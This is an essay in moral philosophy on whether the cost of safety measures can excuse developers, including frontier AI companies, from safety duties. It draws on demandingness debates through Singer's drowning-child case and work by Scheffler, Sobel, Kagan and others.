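# Whether the cost of safety measures excuses developers from safety duties

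## What it means for a duty to cost too much

On many moral theories, a duty lapses when fulfilling it would cost a person too much. Philosophers have developed this idea mostly for charity and rescue, where the duty falls on a donor or a passer-by, but people who build dangerous things can appeal to it too. Suppose a developer knows of a measure that would make its product safer, such as redesigning a car part or testing an AI system for three more months, but declines because it considers the measure too expensive. Does the expense excuse the developer from taking the measure?

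The developer wants to be excused from a safety duty, which is a moral duty to take measures that reduce the risk one's activity imposes on others. Hardly anyone thinks this duty is unlimited, since a car would be perfectly safe only if it never moved. But "too expensive" can mean at least three things, and a developer who shows that a duty is too expensive in one sense has not yet shown that it is in the others.

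### Three readings of the plea

On the boldest reading, the developer never had a duty to take a safety measure that costs too much. Safety duties then extend only to a demandingness limit, the point beyond which the cost to the agent means that morality no longer requires the act. A developer who pleads this can still admit that the safer course would have been better. The philosopher Brian McElwee argues in *Demandingness objections in ethics* that demandingness objections mainly concern what a theory makes obligatory, and much less how it ranks the options. People often judge heroism this way, ranking a stranger who donates a kidney above themselves without concluding that they have to donate one too. If the plea works, the developer did nothing wrong and has nothing to apologise for.

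The other two readings assume that the developer had a duty and broke it. J. L. Austin (1956) illustrated the difference between them with a man who drops a tea-tray. If the man explains that an emotional storm was about to break out, he is justifying himself. He accepts responsibility for dropping the tray but denies that it was a bad thing to do. If he explains that there was a wasp, he is offering an excuse. He admits that dropping the tray was bad but does not accept full responsibility for it.

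Someone who is justified in breaching a duty can still owe compensation. *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, by the legal scholar George Christie (2006), discusses Joel Feinberg's example of a backpacker stranded by a blizzard, who breaks into an empty cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. In the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's terms, the backpacker infringes the owner's right that nobody do this but does not violate it, because he does not act wrongly. Feinberg thinks that he still has to pay for the food and the furniture.

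The lawsuit in Christie's title is similar, except that only property was at stake. A steamship had finished unloading at a dock when a storm made it impossible to get a tug. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they broke, and the waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In 1910 the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the master had been justified in keeping the ship there, but that the shipowners still had to pay for the damage.

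Christie thinks that philosophers have drawn far too much from this case. In his view, nobody owes compensation for property destroyed to save a life, and a private person has no privilege to destroy someone else's property to save his own. Neither side of this dispute seems to help a developer much. If Feinberg is right, a developer that justifiably skips a safety measure still owes something to the people its product injures. If Christie is right, and the same rule applies to endangering people as to damaging docks, then saving its own money does not justify a developer in skipping the measure at all.

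On the last reading, the developer did wrong and asks to be blamed less or not at all. Erin Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, compares two thieves, one desperate for money to treat a sick child and the other stealing for fun. Most people blame the first thief less, and they can do so while still thinking the theft was wrong. For Peter Strawson and R. Jay Wallace, by contrast, an excuse shows that the agent bore no ill will, so the wrongdoing was only apparent. Kelly replies with cases such as a parent under strain who yells at her child. The parent acts intentionally, for reasons we can criticise, and she wrongs the child. Her circumstances change how much blame would be fair, which is a matter of degree.

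Cost as an excuse is the weakest defense a developer could offer, because it concedes that the developer should have taken the safety measure. It matters only when others judge the failure afterward, and doesn't help a developer who is still deciding whether to take the measure.

People ordinarily call all three excuses. Many philosophers use the word only for the last, an excuse in the strict sense. But as Marcia Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses*, they have found it difficult to agree on exactly what separates excuses from justifications.

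### Which costs count

The cost of a duty to an agent is whatever the agent loses or forgoes by fulfilling it. A donor is poorer after the donation, and a developer that hires more testers has to pay them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the example of someone who has to forgo money because she could make it only by telling a lie. A developer that delays a launch also forgoes gains, which may well be larger than the testers' wages. Some philosophers also count the loss of freedom to run one's own life. Suppose two careers would suit a person equally well, but one would do slightly more good for others. On this view, she may still be free to choose the other one, because the main course of her life is hers to decide.

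Any measure of a duty's cost needs a baseline. The philosopher David Sobel, in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, suggests comparing how an agent fares by complying with how they would fare by not complying. If a testing programme costs a developer $40 million, and skipping it would bring $25 million in fines and lost customers, the developer can claim a cost of $15 million. Sobel finds it perverse that, on this baseline, even a very strict morality would stop being demanding in a society that watched and punished people closely enough. This seems less strange for companies, and it means that a developer has less to complain about where regulators and courts already make carelessness expensive.

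Losses to other people don't count toward the complaint that a duty is too demanding; only the costs to the person under the duty do. In Sobel's main example, Sally will die, through no fault of her own, unless she gets a kidney, and Harry could give her one of his and live. Most people who believe in a demandingness limit would say that it is too demanding to require Harry to give up the kidney. Sally stands to lose far more than he does, yet nobody says that a morality which lets Harry keep his kidney is too demanding on *her*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that counting everyone's costs equally would lead to something like the impartial adding-up that the complaint was directed against.

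A developer can easily confuse a cost to the agent, who has the duty, with a third-party cost, which is a loss that fulfilling the duty brings to other people. Suppose a company says that further testing of a medical AI system would be too costly because the company would lose a year of sales and patients would go a year without the system. The lost sales are a cost to the agent, and the patients' loss is a third-party cost. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a government offering to make up the company's whole loss. The company would then lose nothing by testing, but the patients would still have to wait. Their loss may be the better argument against testing, but it concerns whether testing does more good than harm, so anyone who makes it also has to count the people whom the system might injure without further testing.

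### Helping and not harming

How far a given cost excuses someone from a duty also depends on the kind of duty. A duty of aid is a duty to help people whose danger one did not create. Someone who has a phone and sees a stranger collapse in the street has a duty of aid to call an ambulance. A negative duty is a duty not to do something to others, such as harm them or lie to them. A man selling a used car with worn-out brakes has a negative duty not to tell the buyer that the brakes are fine.

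Duties of aid and negative duties can both burden the people who have them. The caller misses her train, and the seller gets less for his car. But the duty of aid takes up the caller's time or money for somebody else's benefit, while the negative duty only rules out one way for the seller to benefit himself. Philosophers have worked much less on whether negative duties can cost too much than on whether duties of aid can, and they disagree about it more. Many think that a burden on the agent never makes an otherwise wrong killing or lie right.

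Safety duties share features with both duties to aid and duties not to harm. A duty to install a guard rail looks like a duty to aid because it requires the builder to do something. But the rail protects people from a danger that the builder created.

### Where the objection came from

The best-known argument that a duty can require too much, the demandingness objection, started as a complaint against consequentialism, the family of theories on which the right act is always the one with the best outcome, counting everybody's interests equally. Taken literally, such a theory makes it wrong to spend an evening watching television if one could be volunteering at a food bank, and wrong to volunteer at the food bank if one could do more good delivering medical aid abroad. It would also require a person to die to save two strangers. No act could be both admirable and optional. Critics object that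 morality cannot require that much of people.

Bernard Williams gave an influential early statement in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He imagined George, a chemist with strong moral objections to chemical and biological weapons, whom others urge to take a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and the weapons will be developed sooner. A utilitarian, a consequentialist who measures outcomes by happiness, would tell George to accept. Williams disagreed. He thought it "absurd" to demand that a man step aside from a project around which he has built his life because the utilitarian calculation goes against it. A utilitarian can include George's misery in the laboratory in that calculation, but Williams objected to treating George's deepest commitments as just another entry in it, so that other people's actions determine what George must do.

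George is an odd founding example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. He presumably thinks that taking the job would be wrong, not merely that he may turn it down, and that is a different complaint from one about cost. A cost also doesn't have to threaten anyone's identity to count, since a morality that never allowed an evening off would already seem excessive. A developer should also be wary of relying on George's case. If it argues that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway, it is making the argument for taking the job, and Williams favored refusing.

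Sobel uses the life of Harriet Tubman to show the force of the objection that a moral theory can demand too much. Tubman travelled back into Maryland between 13 and 19 times to lead enslaved people to freedom, despite a reward for her capture and a head injury that caused seizures. She could probably have made one more trip, but the objector holds that a standard that makes her immorally selfish for not doing so is unsuitable for human beings. Some consequentialists accept the demands anyway and say the fault is in us, not in the theory. The limit that a developer would like to borrow is therefore disputed even within moral philosophy, where it originated.

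### From passers-by to developers

This history typically concerns whether a bystander has to help somebody in trouble. None of it is about companies, or about people who endanger others. Harry, for example, did not make Sally ill. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) is in a different position, because its own activity puts at risk the people its safety measures protect.

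Sobel argues that the objection that a duty costs too much does not get its force from the size of the cost. In a reversed version of the kidney case, a woman will die unless she takes a kidney from someone who hasn't agreed to give it. Forbidding her to take it demands more of her than anyone was asking of Harry. Yet people who think Harry may keep his kidney do not think she may take one. To hold both views, Sobel thinks, they must already believe that causing a harm is much worse than allowing one, and the objection gets its force from that belief. If he is right, showing that a safety measure is expensive is not enough to excuse a developer from taking it. The developer would first have to show that skipping the measure merely allows harm.

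The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes this conclusion. A duty not to kill even to save one's own life is clearly demanding, and some philosophers think it is sometimes too demanding. It therefore makes sense to object that a duty is too demanding whether the duty forbids causing harm or allowing it. That seems right, and it means a developer can coherently plead that safety measures cost too much, though it doesn't show that the plea succeeds.

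*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) argues instead that utilitarianism is objectionable because it makes people responsible for too much, and that the welfare costs are a "red herring". Williams made a similar complaint about unlimited responsibility. This view is less favorable to developers, because a bystander can deny being responsible for all the world's famines much more easily than a company can deny being responsible for the risks of its own product.

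Developers also choose what they do. Sobel notes that a person who freely makes many promises to help people can hardly complain afterwards that keeping them is a burden, even though the help is as burdensome as it would have been without the promises. It is an open question whether entering a dangerous line of business is enough like making a promise. It is also doubtful whether a company can have this sort of complaint at all, since it has no life of its own to run.

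Seven cases illustrate these difficulties, one or two at a time. The first is Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond. It raises the questions of how much a passer-by must give up for someone whose danger she had no part in, and whether she has a personal prerogative, a permission to give her own interests more weight than an impartial view would. In the second case she pushed the child in, and the issue is whether she can still plead the same cost. The third, about a taxi driver and an opening bridge, replaces certain harm with a chance of it, and tests whether cost counts for more against a duty not to endanger people than against a duty not to hurt them. The fourth is a group of court cases about a coal mine, a cricket ground and a burning tree, in which judges had to decide how expensive a precaution must be before the law lets someone leave it out. The fifth is the Ford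 Pinto, a small American car of the 1970s with a vulnerable fuel tank, which raises the question of whether a company's loss of money counts in the way that a person's loss does. In the sixth, Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause under certain conditions and later withdrew the promise, and the issue is whether a developer can plead the cost of a burden it chose to take on. In the seventh, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work at their own expense in 2026, which raises the question of how much is left of the claim that such costs are too high to require if developers can bear them.

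## A child in a pond: cost as a limit on the duty to help

The philosopher Peter Singer introduced the pond example in his essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). A passer-by sees a child drowning in shallow water. She can wade in and pull the child out, and the only harm to her will be muddy clothes. She did nothing to put the child there, so her duty is one of aid. Almost everyone agrees that she has this duty and that muddy clothes don't excuse her from it.

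Singer used the case to argue that we ought to prevent bad things whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Well-off people can save lives by giving money to famine relief, so on his principle they act wrongly if they spend the money on luxuries instead.

Critics reply that the pond is special because the child is close by, the passer-by can see whom she would be saving, and nobody else can do it. Singer denied that any of this matters. Some philosophers, however, hold that emergencies create a separate and stronger duty of rescue, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that supports them. Suppose the passer-by is hurrying to make a donation that cannot wait and that will save two lives. Many people think it would be wrong for her not to stop for the child, even though stopping would be wrong if rescue were just one more way of doing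 good.

Wet clothes are such a small loss that we can learn little from them about how much a rescuer has to give up, whichever side is right about famine relief.

### Raising the price

The passer-by loses more in three other versions of the rescue. In the first, she will miss a meeting and lose her job. In the second, she will lose both legs to machinery under the water. In the third, she will get the child to the bank and then drown.

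Invented numbers make it easier to compare what different philosophers would tell her. Suppose her life and the child's are each worth 60 units. She loses 20 units if she loses her legs, 3 if she loses her job, and 0.01 if her clothes get wet.

Singer and Shelly Kagan, who defended a very demanding morality in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), think that a large sacrifice by the agent is no objection to a duty. The rescuer's losses count, but only as much as anyone else's. She therefore has to give up her clothes, her job or her legs to save the child, who would lose more. If the rescue would kill her, she may choose whether to attempt it, since one person dies either way, but she has to die if that would save two children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pond case alone doesn't establish so demanding a duty. Singer's argument relies on a duty that nobody disputes,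 and many people would dispute a duty to lose both legs.

Samuel Scheffler proposed a personal prerogative in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). It lets the passer-by multiply her own interests by a fixed factor, say ten, before comparing them with other people's. Her job then counts as 30 against the child's 60, so she still has to go in. Her legs count as 200 and her life as 600, so she may keep either. She must save the child only if she would lose less than 6 units. Losing her job might well reach that threshold if it meant losing her home and never working again.

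She has to give up more when more children are in the water. Four children stand to lose 240 units in total, which is more than 200, so she has to give up her legs to save them. She has to give up her life to save eleven.

Other philosophers let the factor grow with the size of the loss. In one illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may refuse a headache only if others would gain less than five times as much, while she may refuse to lose her legs or her life if they would gain less than twenty or thirty times as much. The factor for a job would be between five and twenty. Three units times any factor below twenty is less than 60, so she still has to save the child. But if the factor is twenty for her legs and thirty for her life, she has to give up her legs only to save at least seven children, and her life only to save at least thirty-one.

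On the fourth position, nobody ever has to accept certain losses, however much good they would do. Being tortured to death is the usual example. This absolute limit doesn't determine which smaller losses people must accept, so a defender needs another rule for those. If the limit is the loss of her legs, the passer-by could have to give up her job to save one child but may keep her legs even if a thousand children drown.

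The table gives the smallest number of children for whom she has to attempt the rescue.

| Cost to the passer-by | Singer and Kagan | Fixed factor of ten | Growing factor | Ceiling at the loss of her legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet clothes (0.01 units) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Her job (3 units) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Her legs (20 units) | 1 | 4 | 7 | never |
| Her life (60 units) | 2 | 11 | 31 | never |

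Different numbers would change the entries, but the pattern is fairly robust. The positions disagree about catastrophic losses and mostly agree about moderate ones. Even a person who played no part in causing the danger can't excuse herself just by showing that a rescue would be expensive. Unless her loss would exceed a ceiling, she has to compare it with what the child would lose.

### Why her own losses may count for more

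Scheffler defended the prerogative on the grounds that people can rank outcomes impartially, by how much good they contain, but also care about their own projects far more than those projects' share of the world's good would justify. He thought an adequate morality should reflect both points of view. Other defenders say that a person's body, time and money would hardly be hers if she had to give them up whenever someone else would gain slightly more, or that she would then matter only as a means of producing good. Kagan suspects that these defenses only restate, in grander language, the claim that people may favor themselves.

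The prerogative permits the passer-by to keep her legs, but it also permits her to sacrifice them to save the child. If she instead had ten times as much reason to protect her own interests as the child's, her legs would outweigh the child's life by 200 to 60. It would then be *wrong* for her to save the child, which hardly anyone believes.

Choosing the factor is harder. With a factor of two, her legs count as only 40, so she has to lose them to save a single child. With a factor of 100, her job counts as 300, so she may let five children drown to keep it. The philosopher Helen Frowe, among others, worries that no single number gives acceptable answers in every case. A factor that grows with the loss partly answers this worry, since it can be low for jobs and high for legs. But it is not obvious what should determine its value for each loss, apart from a wish to match our reactions.

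The size of the permission also depends on the strength of the duty it has to outweigh. Most people think that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a duty to one's own child that is five times as strong. A mother who may prefer one unit for herself to ten for a stranger may then prefer it to only two for her child. In the pond, she would therefore have to lose her legs to save her own child, even though the loss is just as bad for her as it would be if the child were a stranger. A negative duty would presumably also be harder to outweigh, if it too is stronger than the duty to help strangers.

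### The second pond and the hundredth

Suppose the passer-by loses her clothes and an afternoon by saving the child, half a unit in all. The next day she finds another child in another pond, and the day after that a third. With a factor of ten, her loss in each rescue counts as 5 units against the child's 60, so she has to perform it. After 120 rescues she has given up 60 units, as much as she would have lost by dying. The prerogative never lets her refuse any of these rescues, even though it let her refuse to die for one child.

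Applying the factor to the whole series doesn't help, because if every rescue passes the test, so does the sum. The 120 children gain 7,200 units between them, while her total loss counts as 600.

Garrett Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, shows that this problem arises if we accept only that a person has to save a life when the cost to her is trivial. We can accept this duty without accepting consequentialism, and we can still let people give their own interests a great deal of extra weight. But any weighting that leaves the duty in place once also leaves it in place the next time, and the total cost becomes extreme. Cullity thinks we are continually in a situation like the long row of ponds, because there are so many desperately needy people whom we can help at a distance.

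One response is to accept the total. A defender of the prerogative who accepts it asks for less than Singer did, since no one has to make a sacrifice that is large compared with the good it does. But many people still cannot believe that a person could owe strangers every afternoon of her life.

The alternative is to look at her life as a whole. The simplest way to do this is to cap the total she must give up. But once she reached the cap, she would be allowed to let a child drown rather than spend a dollar.

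Theron Pummer, in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), instead lets the factor rise with a person's total past sacrifice. Suppose that after many rescues the passer-by's factor has risen from ten to 120. Losing another afternoon now counts as 60 units, so she may walk on. But if saving the next child would only get her clothes wet, that counts as little more than one unit, and she still has to wade in. This seems better than a cap, because it lets her stop making large sacrifices but still requires easy rescues.

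The factor might also fall for someone who has wrongly walked past many drowning children, so that she has to make a sacrifice a more generous person could refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who take up charity work in retirement because they want to "give back" may be responding to something like this. It also suggests that people may never leave a child to drown just to keep their clothes dry, however much they have helped before, and that even someone who has always been selfish doesn't have to die to save two strangers.

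Safety duties also recur, since a frontier developer has to test each new model it trains. If the lifetime views carry over, a developer that objects to the cost of one test must also count what it spent, or saved, on earlier ones. A developer with a careful record might then have a stronger excuse than a careless one. However, these views concern duties to aid, and having often refrained from hurting people doesn't give anyone permission to hurt them.

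### Only a fair share

Liam Murphy limits the duty to help to what each person would owe if everyone complied. Suppose that ending a famine would cost each well-off person $200 if they all paid, but most pay nothing. A consequentialist would tell the few who do pay to keep giving, possibly until they have given thousands. Murphy thinks they still owe only $200.

His complaint is about fairness. In *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, the philosopher Stephen White reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. If the burdens of helping would be fairly divided when everyone does their part, then each person's fair share is what they would do in that situation. Nobody should have to do more than their fair share, so a duty should not become heavier because other people ignore it.

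Since this argument doesn't depend on cost, it gives strange results when costs are very high or very low. If two people are drowning and only one person can reach them, she has nobody to share the burden with, and Murphy's principle allows morality to require her to die for them. At the other extreme, suppose two bystanders can save a third person's life for $20, and one of them refuses to pay his $10. On Murphy's view, the other has no duty to pay the full $20. Scheffler's prerogative gives the more believable answer in both cases.

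White thinks the argument goes wrong when it moves from unfairness to permission. A bystander who pays the whole $20 has a legitimate complaint against the man who refused, but that doesn't show that she may let someone die. If she doesn't bear the consequences of his refusal, the victim will. Murphy answers a related objection by saying that the victims of other people's failures have not had to take on anyone else's responsibilities. That may be so, but it is a poor answer to a person who is about to die over $10. A developer whose rivals skip their safety measures could make Murphy's complaint, and would face the same reply on behalf of whoever is in danger.

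### Whose loss is it?

Anyone who calls it too demanding to require the passer-by to lose her legs is counting her 20 units and setting aside the child's 60. Sobel would say that this, as with Harry's kidney, presupposes a difference between causing a loss and allowing one.

He considers a reply from Fiona Woollard, who proposes that it should generally be reasonable to expect people to choose to do what morality asks. This would explain why we look at the passer-by's losses in particular, since the passer-by, unlike the child, has to make a choice.

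Sobel answers first that the reply must assume both that morality never requires more than a person has good reason to do and that a person's reasons strongly favor herself. He considers this pair controversial and finds the two assumptions less tempting together than apart. If there are powerful reasons to save children, perhaps it *is* reasonable to expect someone to give up her legs. He also answers that Woollard still needs the distinction between causing and allowing to explain why the woman in the reversed kidney case may not take a kidney.

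Brian McElwee gives a more psychological explanation: people find it hard to impose large losses on themselves, and he thinks obligations have to take account of ordinary human motivation. White objects that what people can bring themselves to do depends partly on their upbringing and on what they believe they have to do. Many people also find it very hard to disobey an authority that orders something evil, but we don't conclude that they are permitted to obey.

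Sobel attacks an ambitious version of the objection, which treats high cost as a basic flaw in a moral theory. He leaves open a modest version, which treats our sense that a duty is too demanding as evidence of some other mistake in the theory. The modest version may be enough for the passer-by. If she is permitted to keep her legs, it matters little to her whether the reason is the cost itself or the fact that she would only be allowing a death, but the difference matters much more to a developer.

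### The guard and the horn

A strict limit on what people have to do for others also has problems. White points out that beyond the limit, it makes no difference how badly anyone needs help. If the limit allows the passer-by to keep her legs rather than attempt a rescue, she may do so even if a thousand or a million children drown.

Kyle York's *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* (2024) uses a story about a village to argue against ceilings on what morality can demand. The villagers take turns keeping watch at night, and they have agreed that a guard who sees attackers will blow a horn. The horn wakes everyone but also draws the attackers to the guard. One night a guard sees attackers coming. She agreed to the arrangement and slept safely while others kept watch, and the whole village now depends on her. It seems she has to blow the horn even if it kills her.

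A defender of ceilings can say that we should judge a rule by its usual cost, which is low here because attacks are rare. York replies that the guard still seems to have the duty even if attackers come every few nights. The defender can also say that ordinary morality becomes this harsh only in unusual circumstances, while consequentialism is harsh in almost all of them. York answers that nobody can survey every possible circumstance to check this. Even the ordinary duty to look after one's children has a terrible cost in a famine or a war, and there have been many of both. He concludes that the cost a person has to accept depends on the reasons for accepting it.

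One of the journal's reviewers offered York a counterexample in which a captured villager will see his family tortured unless he reveals where the village is. The reviewer's thought is that nobody could expect the villager to keep silent, whatever the stakes. York suspects that this reaction comes from what the man owes his family. If the enemy were torturing only a soldier, and the secret were nuclear codes that would destroy civilization, it would be easier to see giving them up as a failure. We might then excuse him in the strict sense, because he broke a duty but does not deserve much blame.

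The guard made an agreement, though, and the parent has a child to look after. A passer-by has neither kind of tie to the child in the pond. Someone could therefore drop the ceiling for guards and parents but keep it for strangers. The passer-by would then still be allowed to let the thousand children drown, and the ceiling would not obviously apply to anyone who had chosen a dangerous line of work.

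York doesn't object to limits that vary with the reasons for a sacrifice, such as Scheffler's, but White does. He argues that if the limit varies, anyone who objects to a particular sacrifice has to say that it isn't worth the good it would do, and he doubts that many people want to say this about a pair of new shoes and a stranger's medicine. He is probably right about the shoes. But people who think that the passer-by may keep her legs are making the same kind of comparison, and it doesn't seem embarrassing in that case.

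### Having to answer for everyone

White's own diagnosis is that demanding theories make people responsible for too much, in the sense of what they have to answer for. Suppose a swimmer drowns at a crowded beach because nobody was paying attention. The sunbathers failed to notice too, but only the lifeguard has to answer for the death, because watching the water was his job. Utilitarianism gives everyone that kind of responsibility for the whole world. Whenever someone buys shoes, she would have to be able to explain why she didn't buy medicine for a stranger instead.

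If this is the problem, Scheffler's prerogative doesn't solve it. It strengthens the shopper's defense by letting her give her shoes extra weight because they are hers. But she still has to answer for everyone she could have helped, which is what White finds oppressive. White's account also explains why people complain much more about duties of aid than about negative duties, which make a person answer only for harm she herself causes.

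The pond is a difficult case for White, however. There is one child, a few yards away, and the passer-by has to answer for walking past. Nobody thinks this is too much responsibility. Yet most people will accept her answer if she says she would have lost both legs, but not if she says she would have ruined her shoes. The size of her loss seems to matter even though her responsibility is the same. White claims only to have made sense of the objection, not to have vindicated it. He also allows that being responsible for so much may itself reduce her well-being, which would make it one more loss to her.

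### Why should morality be affordable?

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Care and demandingness*, asks why anyone would expect a guarantee that morality will demand little of us, when we expect no such guarantee elsewhere. A driver who took a wrong turn three hours ago faces a long drive back, but that is no evidence that he took the right road. An expensive treatment may still be worth having if the alternative is losing one's legs. If the passer-by cares about children's lives in the way she cares about her own legs, then how much she has to give up to protect them depends on the world she lives in, which might have very few ponds or one on every corner.

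Most of us accept that morality can require a great deal in a war or an emergency, but people seem to resist a morality that takes over ordinary life. Carlsmith notes that a defender of demanding duties can answer that ordinary life is already a kind of emergency, because it contains so much preventable death.

He allows that a limit makes more sense if morality is a set of rules that people adopt to live together. Moral duties would then be rather like taxes, which can't be so high that nobody would vote for them or pay them. But the people in the water would vote too, and someone who didn't know whether she would be in the water or on the bank might vote for quite a demanding duty.

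## The person who pushed the child in: cost and the duty not to harm

Singer's passer-by had nothing to do with the child's fall into the pond. Suppose instead that the only person who can reach her is someone else. He might be a stumbler who, through no fault of his own, knocked her in when a paving stone gave way under him. He might be a cyclist who knocked her in because he was reading his phone. Or he might be the pond's owner, who never touched her but dug the pond to sell fishing permits and left it unfenced, so that she wandered in.

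Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland (2011), in *How Much for the Child?*, think that a passer-by has to accept a moderate loss to save the child. She must sacrifice her clothes and probably a finger, but she may keep her leg. They think hardly anyone would deny that she would have to give up far more if she had pushed the child in.

Judith Lichtenberg, in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, agrees that people who put the child in the water, even by accident, have an additional reason to get her out. But she points out that we still don't know how much that reason adds. If the passer-by's reason to help is already very strong, the stumbler's extra reason may not make much difference.

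People also have an earlier duty not to put the child in the water. Could a large enough cost ever excuse someone from that duty?

### Harming someone to save oneself

Susanne Burri and Lars Christie compare two mudslide cases in *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*. In the first, a mudslide will kill two villagers unless you run to warn them. You are morally required to miss a date at the cinema to do this, but not to run a real risk of being buried. In the second, you will set off a mudslide that kills two villagers if you cross a certain passage now, but not if you wait. A murderer is chasing you and will catch you if you wait. According to Burri and Christie, most moral philosophers think that you still have to wait.

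Danger to your own life thus excuses failing to warn the villagers, but it does not excuse killing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three possible explanations for this difference.

On one view, a person's own losses weigh against the duty not to harm just as they weigh against the duty to aid, but the duty not to harm is stronger, so the losses seldom outweigh it. For example, a passer-by may leave a child in the water if she would lose her legs in the rescue, but she may not throw a child in to avoid the same loss.

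The encyclopedia illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that a person may intentionally kill an innocent person only if this saves at least 100 others, and that her permission to protect her own life is as strong as a duty to save ten lives. Ten is far short of 100, so saving herself is never enough to justify the killing, but it can decide a close case. If she is among those saved, the killing needs to save only 90 people. The total reaches 100 if we count 89 strangers, her own life as one, and the ten that her permission adds. Similarly, a lie that does too little good when only strangers benefit might be permissible when the liar benefits too. On this view, a developer could therefore cite its own losses, but it would nearly always need much weightier reasons as well.

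Judith Jarvis Thomson, Victor Tadros and Helen Frowe hold that personal cost doesn't count against the duty not to harm at all. Saving enough people might justify a killing, but it makes no difference whether the killer is one of them. In the encyclopedia's example, the killer would still need to save 100 people.

Jonathan Quong and Frances Kamm let personal cost count against some negative duties and not others. Suppose someone has thrown a man off a cliff, and the man will crush you unless you vaporize him with a ray gun. Many people think you may fire, even though he has done nothing wrong. Thomson would say that he has lost his right not to be killed, so you have no duty to him that your own interests must outweigh. Others find it hard to believe that a man can lose a right because somebody threw him. They say that you may care especially about your own life, and that this outweighs your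 duty to him. Their view is supported by the fact that the falling man also seems to be allowed to kill you to stop you from firing, and that an onlooker seemingly must not help either of you.

Some people would also let you divert a runaway trolley from yourself toward a bystander, or blow it up with a bomb that also kills the bystander, but many of them would not let you throw the bystander in front of it. They think personal cost doesn't count when you use someone's death as a means to save yourself, though it may count when you merely foresee the death. The falling man doesn't fit this explanation very well, because you intend to destroy him.

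Developers rarely intend the harm that their products cause, so Quong and Kamm give them more scope to justify it than Thomson does. But in all these cases the person who kills would otherwise die, not just lose money.

### Kagan's challenge

Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that this selectiveness looks inconsistent. If the passer-by may let a child drown to keep her legs, then keeping them evidently matters morally, and it should presumably also matter when she is deciding whether to push a child in.

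A theory that gives people a personal prerogative to favor themselves also needs negative duties, or duties not to harm. If harming were no worse than failing to help, Scheffler's factor of ten would let the passer-by drown one child to keep her legs, or ten children to stay alive, which even consequentialists would forbid. Kagan asks why the prerogative doesn't also permit people to breach those duties.

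One answer, which underlies the encyclopedia's numbers, is that personal cost counts against every duty, though strong duties usually outweigh it. This view is consistent, but it implies that a killer needs to save ten fewer people to justify the killing if she is one of those saved.

Another answer is to build the limit into the duty of aid. Barry and Øverland's principle for the passer-by requires people to prevent something very bad from happening to someone else if they can do so at moderate cost. The principle doesn't give personal cost a weight of its own that might also count against other duties. Frowe also limits the duty to save people without accepting that personal cost can justify harming them. Kagan could still ask why only the duty of aid contains a limit.

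Burri and Christie reason that a duty to prevent every premature death would take over a person's life, whereas a duty never to kill anyone leaves her free to live in many different ways. If the limit exists to protect people's freedom to run their own lives, duties not to harm usually don't need one. This reasoning doesn't cover the person whom the murderer is chasing, who will be killed if she waits, but Burri and Christie still think she has to wait.

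The idea that people own their bodies and property may work better here. If the passer-by may keep her legs because they belong to her, it doesn't follow that she may take the child's life, which belongs to the child. This would explain why she may refuse to be used for someone else's benefit but may not use others for her own. The idea supports Thomson's view more than Quong's, since the bystander on the trolley track also owns his life.

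### When not harming is expensive

Lichtenberg doubts that duties not to harm leave people as free as philosophers assume. Most people can easily avoid killing or robbing anyone, which she thinks is partly why such duties seem so reasonable. But ordinary purchases and journeys now contribute to what she calls "New Harms". Flying and driving help to warm the climate, and buying cheap clothes may support a sweatshop. Someone determined not to contribute would have to investigate where her food, phone and rugs came from, and then give up many of them. That could burden her at least as much as a duty to help the poor.

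One pair of examples seems to show that cost is irrelevant to the duty not to harm. Most people would agree that Emma has less responsibility to help the homeless if it would cost her $10,000. But if James will lose $10,000 unless he kills his uncle, his duty not to kill him is just as strong.

Lichtenberg replies that murder is a misleading example. We make allowances for someone who robs a bank under threat or steals to feed hungry children. In cases of careless accidents, courts ask how much a precaution would have cost. She concludes that personal cost should count toward both the duty to help and the duty not to harm, or toward neither.

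The examples of the thief and the bank robber don't quite establish this. Lichtenberg describes their circumstances as lessening their guilt without necessarily removing it, which may amount only to an excuse in the strict sense. She thinks the difference between a weaker duty and a milder judgment is merely theoretical, but it seems to matter in practice to someone who hasn't acted yet and wants to know whether she may.

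The accident cases are better evidence, because in them a high enough cost can mean that a person did nothing wrong by leaving out a precaution. The pond owner's failure to put up a fence also looks more like leaving out a precaution than like murder.

Lichtenberg thinks people should change their habits, and she doesn't infer that duties not to harm are weaker than we thought. She thinks acting together would make the change easier. When San Francisco banned plastic bags from supermarkets, for example, shoppers no longer had to find out for themselves which bags did the least damage. How hard it is to avoid a harm therefore depends partly on what others do. If every pond owner has to put up a fence, none of them loses customers to a rival who charges less because he doesn't have one.

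### Before the fall and after it

Barry and Øverland's *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016) distinguishes two ways in which a duty can be strict. People may be barred from citing cost as a reason not to comply, and those who fail to comply may have to bear heavy costs to put things right. The duty not to break a stranger's arm is strict in both ways, but the duty not to be rude is strict in neither, since people may sometimes be rude when politeness would be very costly, and an apology is normally enough afterwards.

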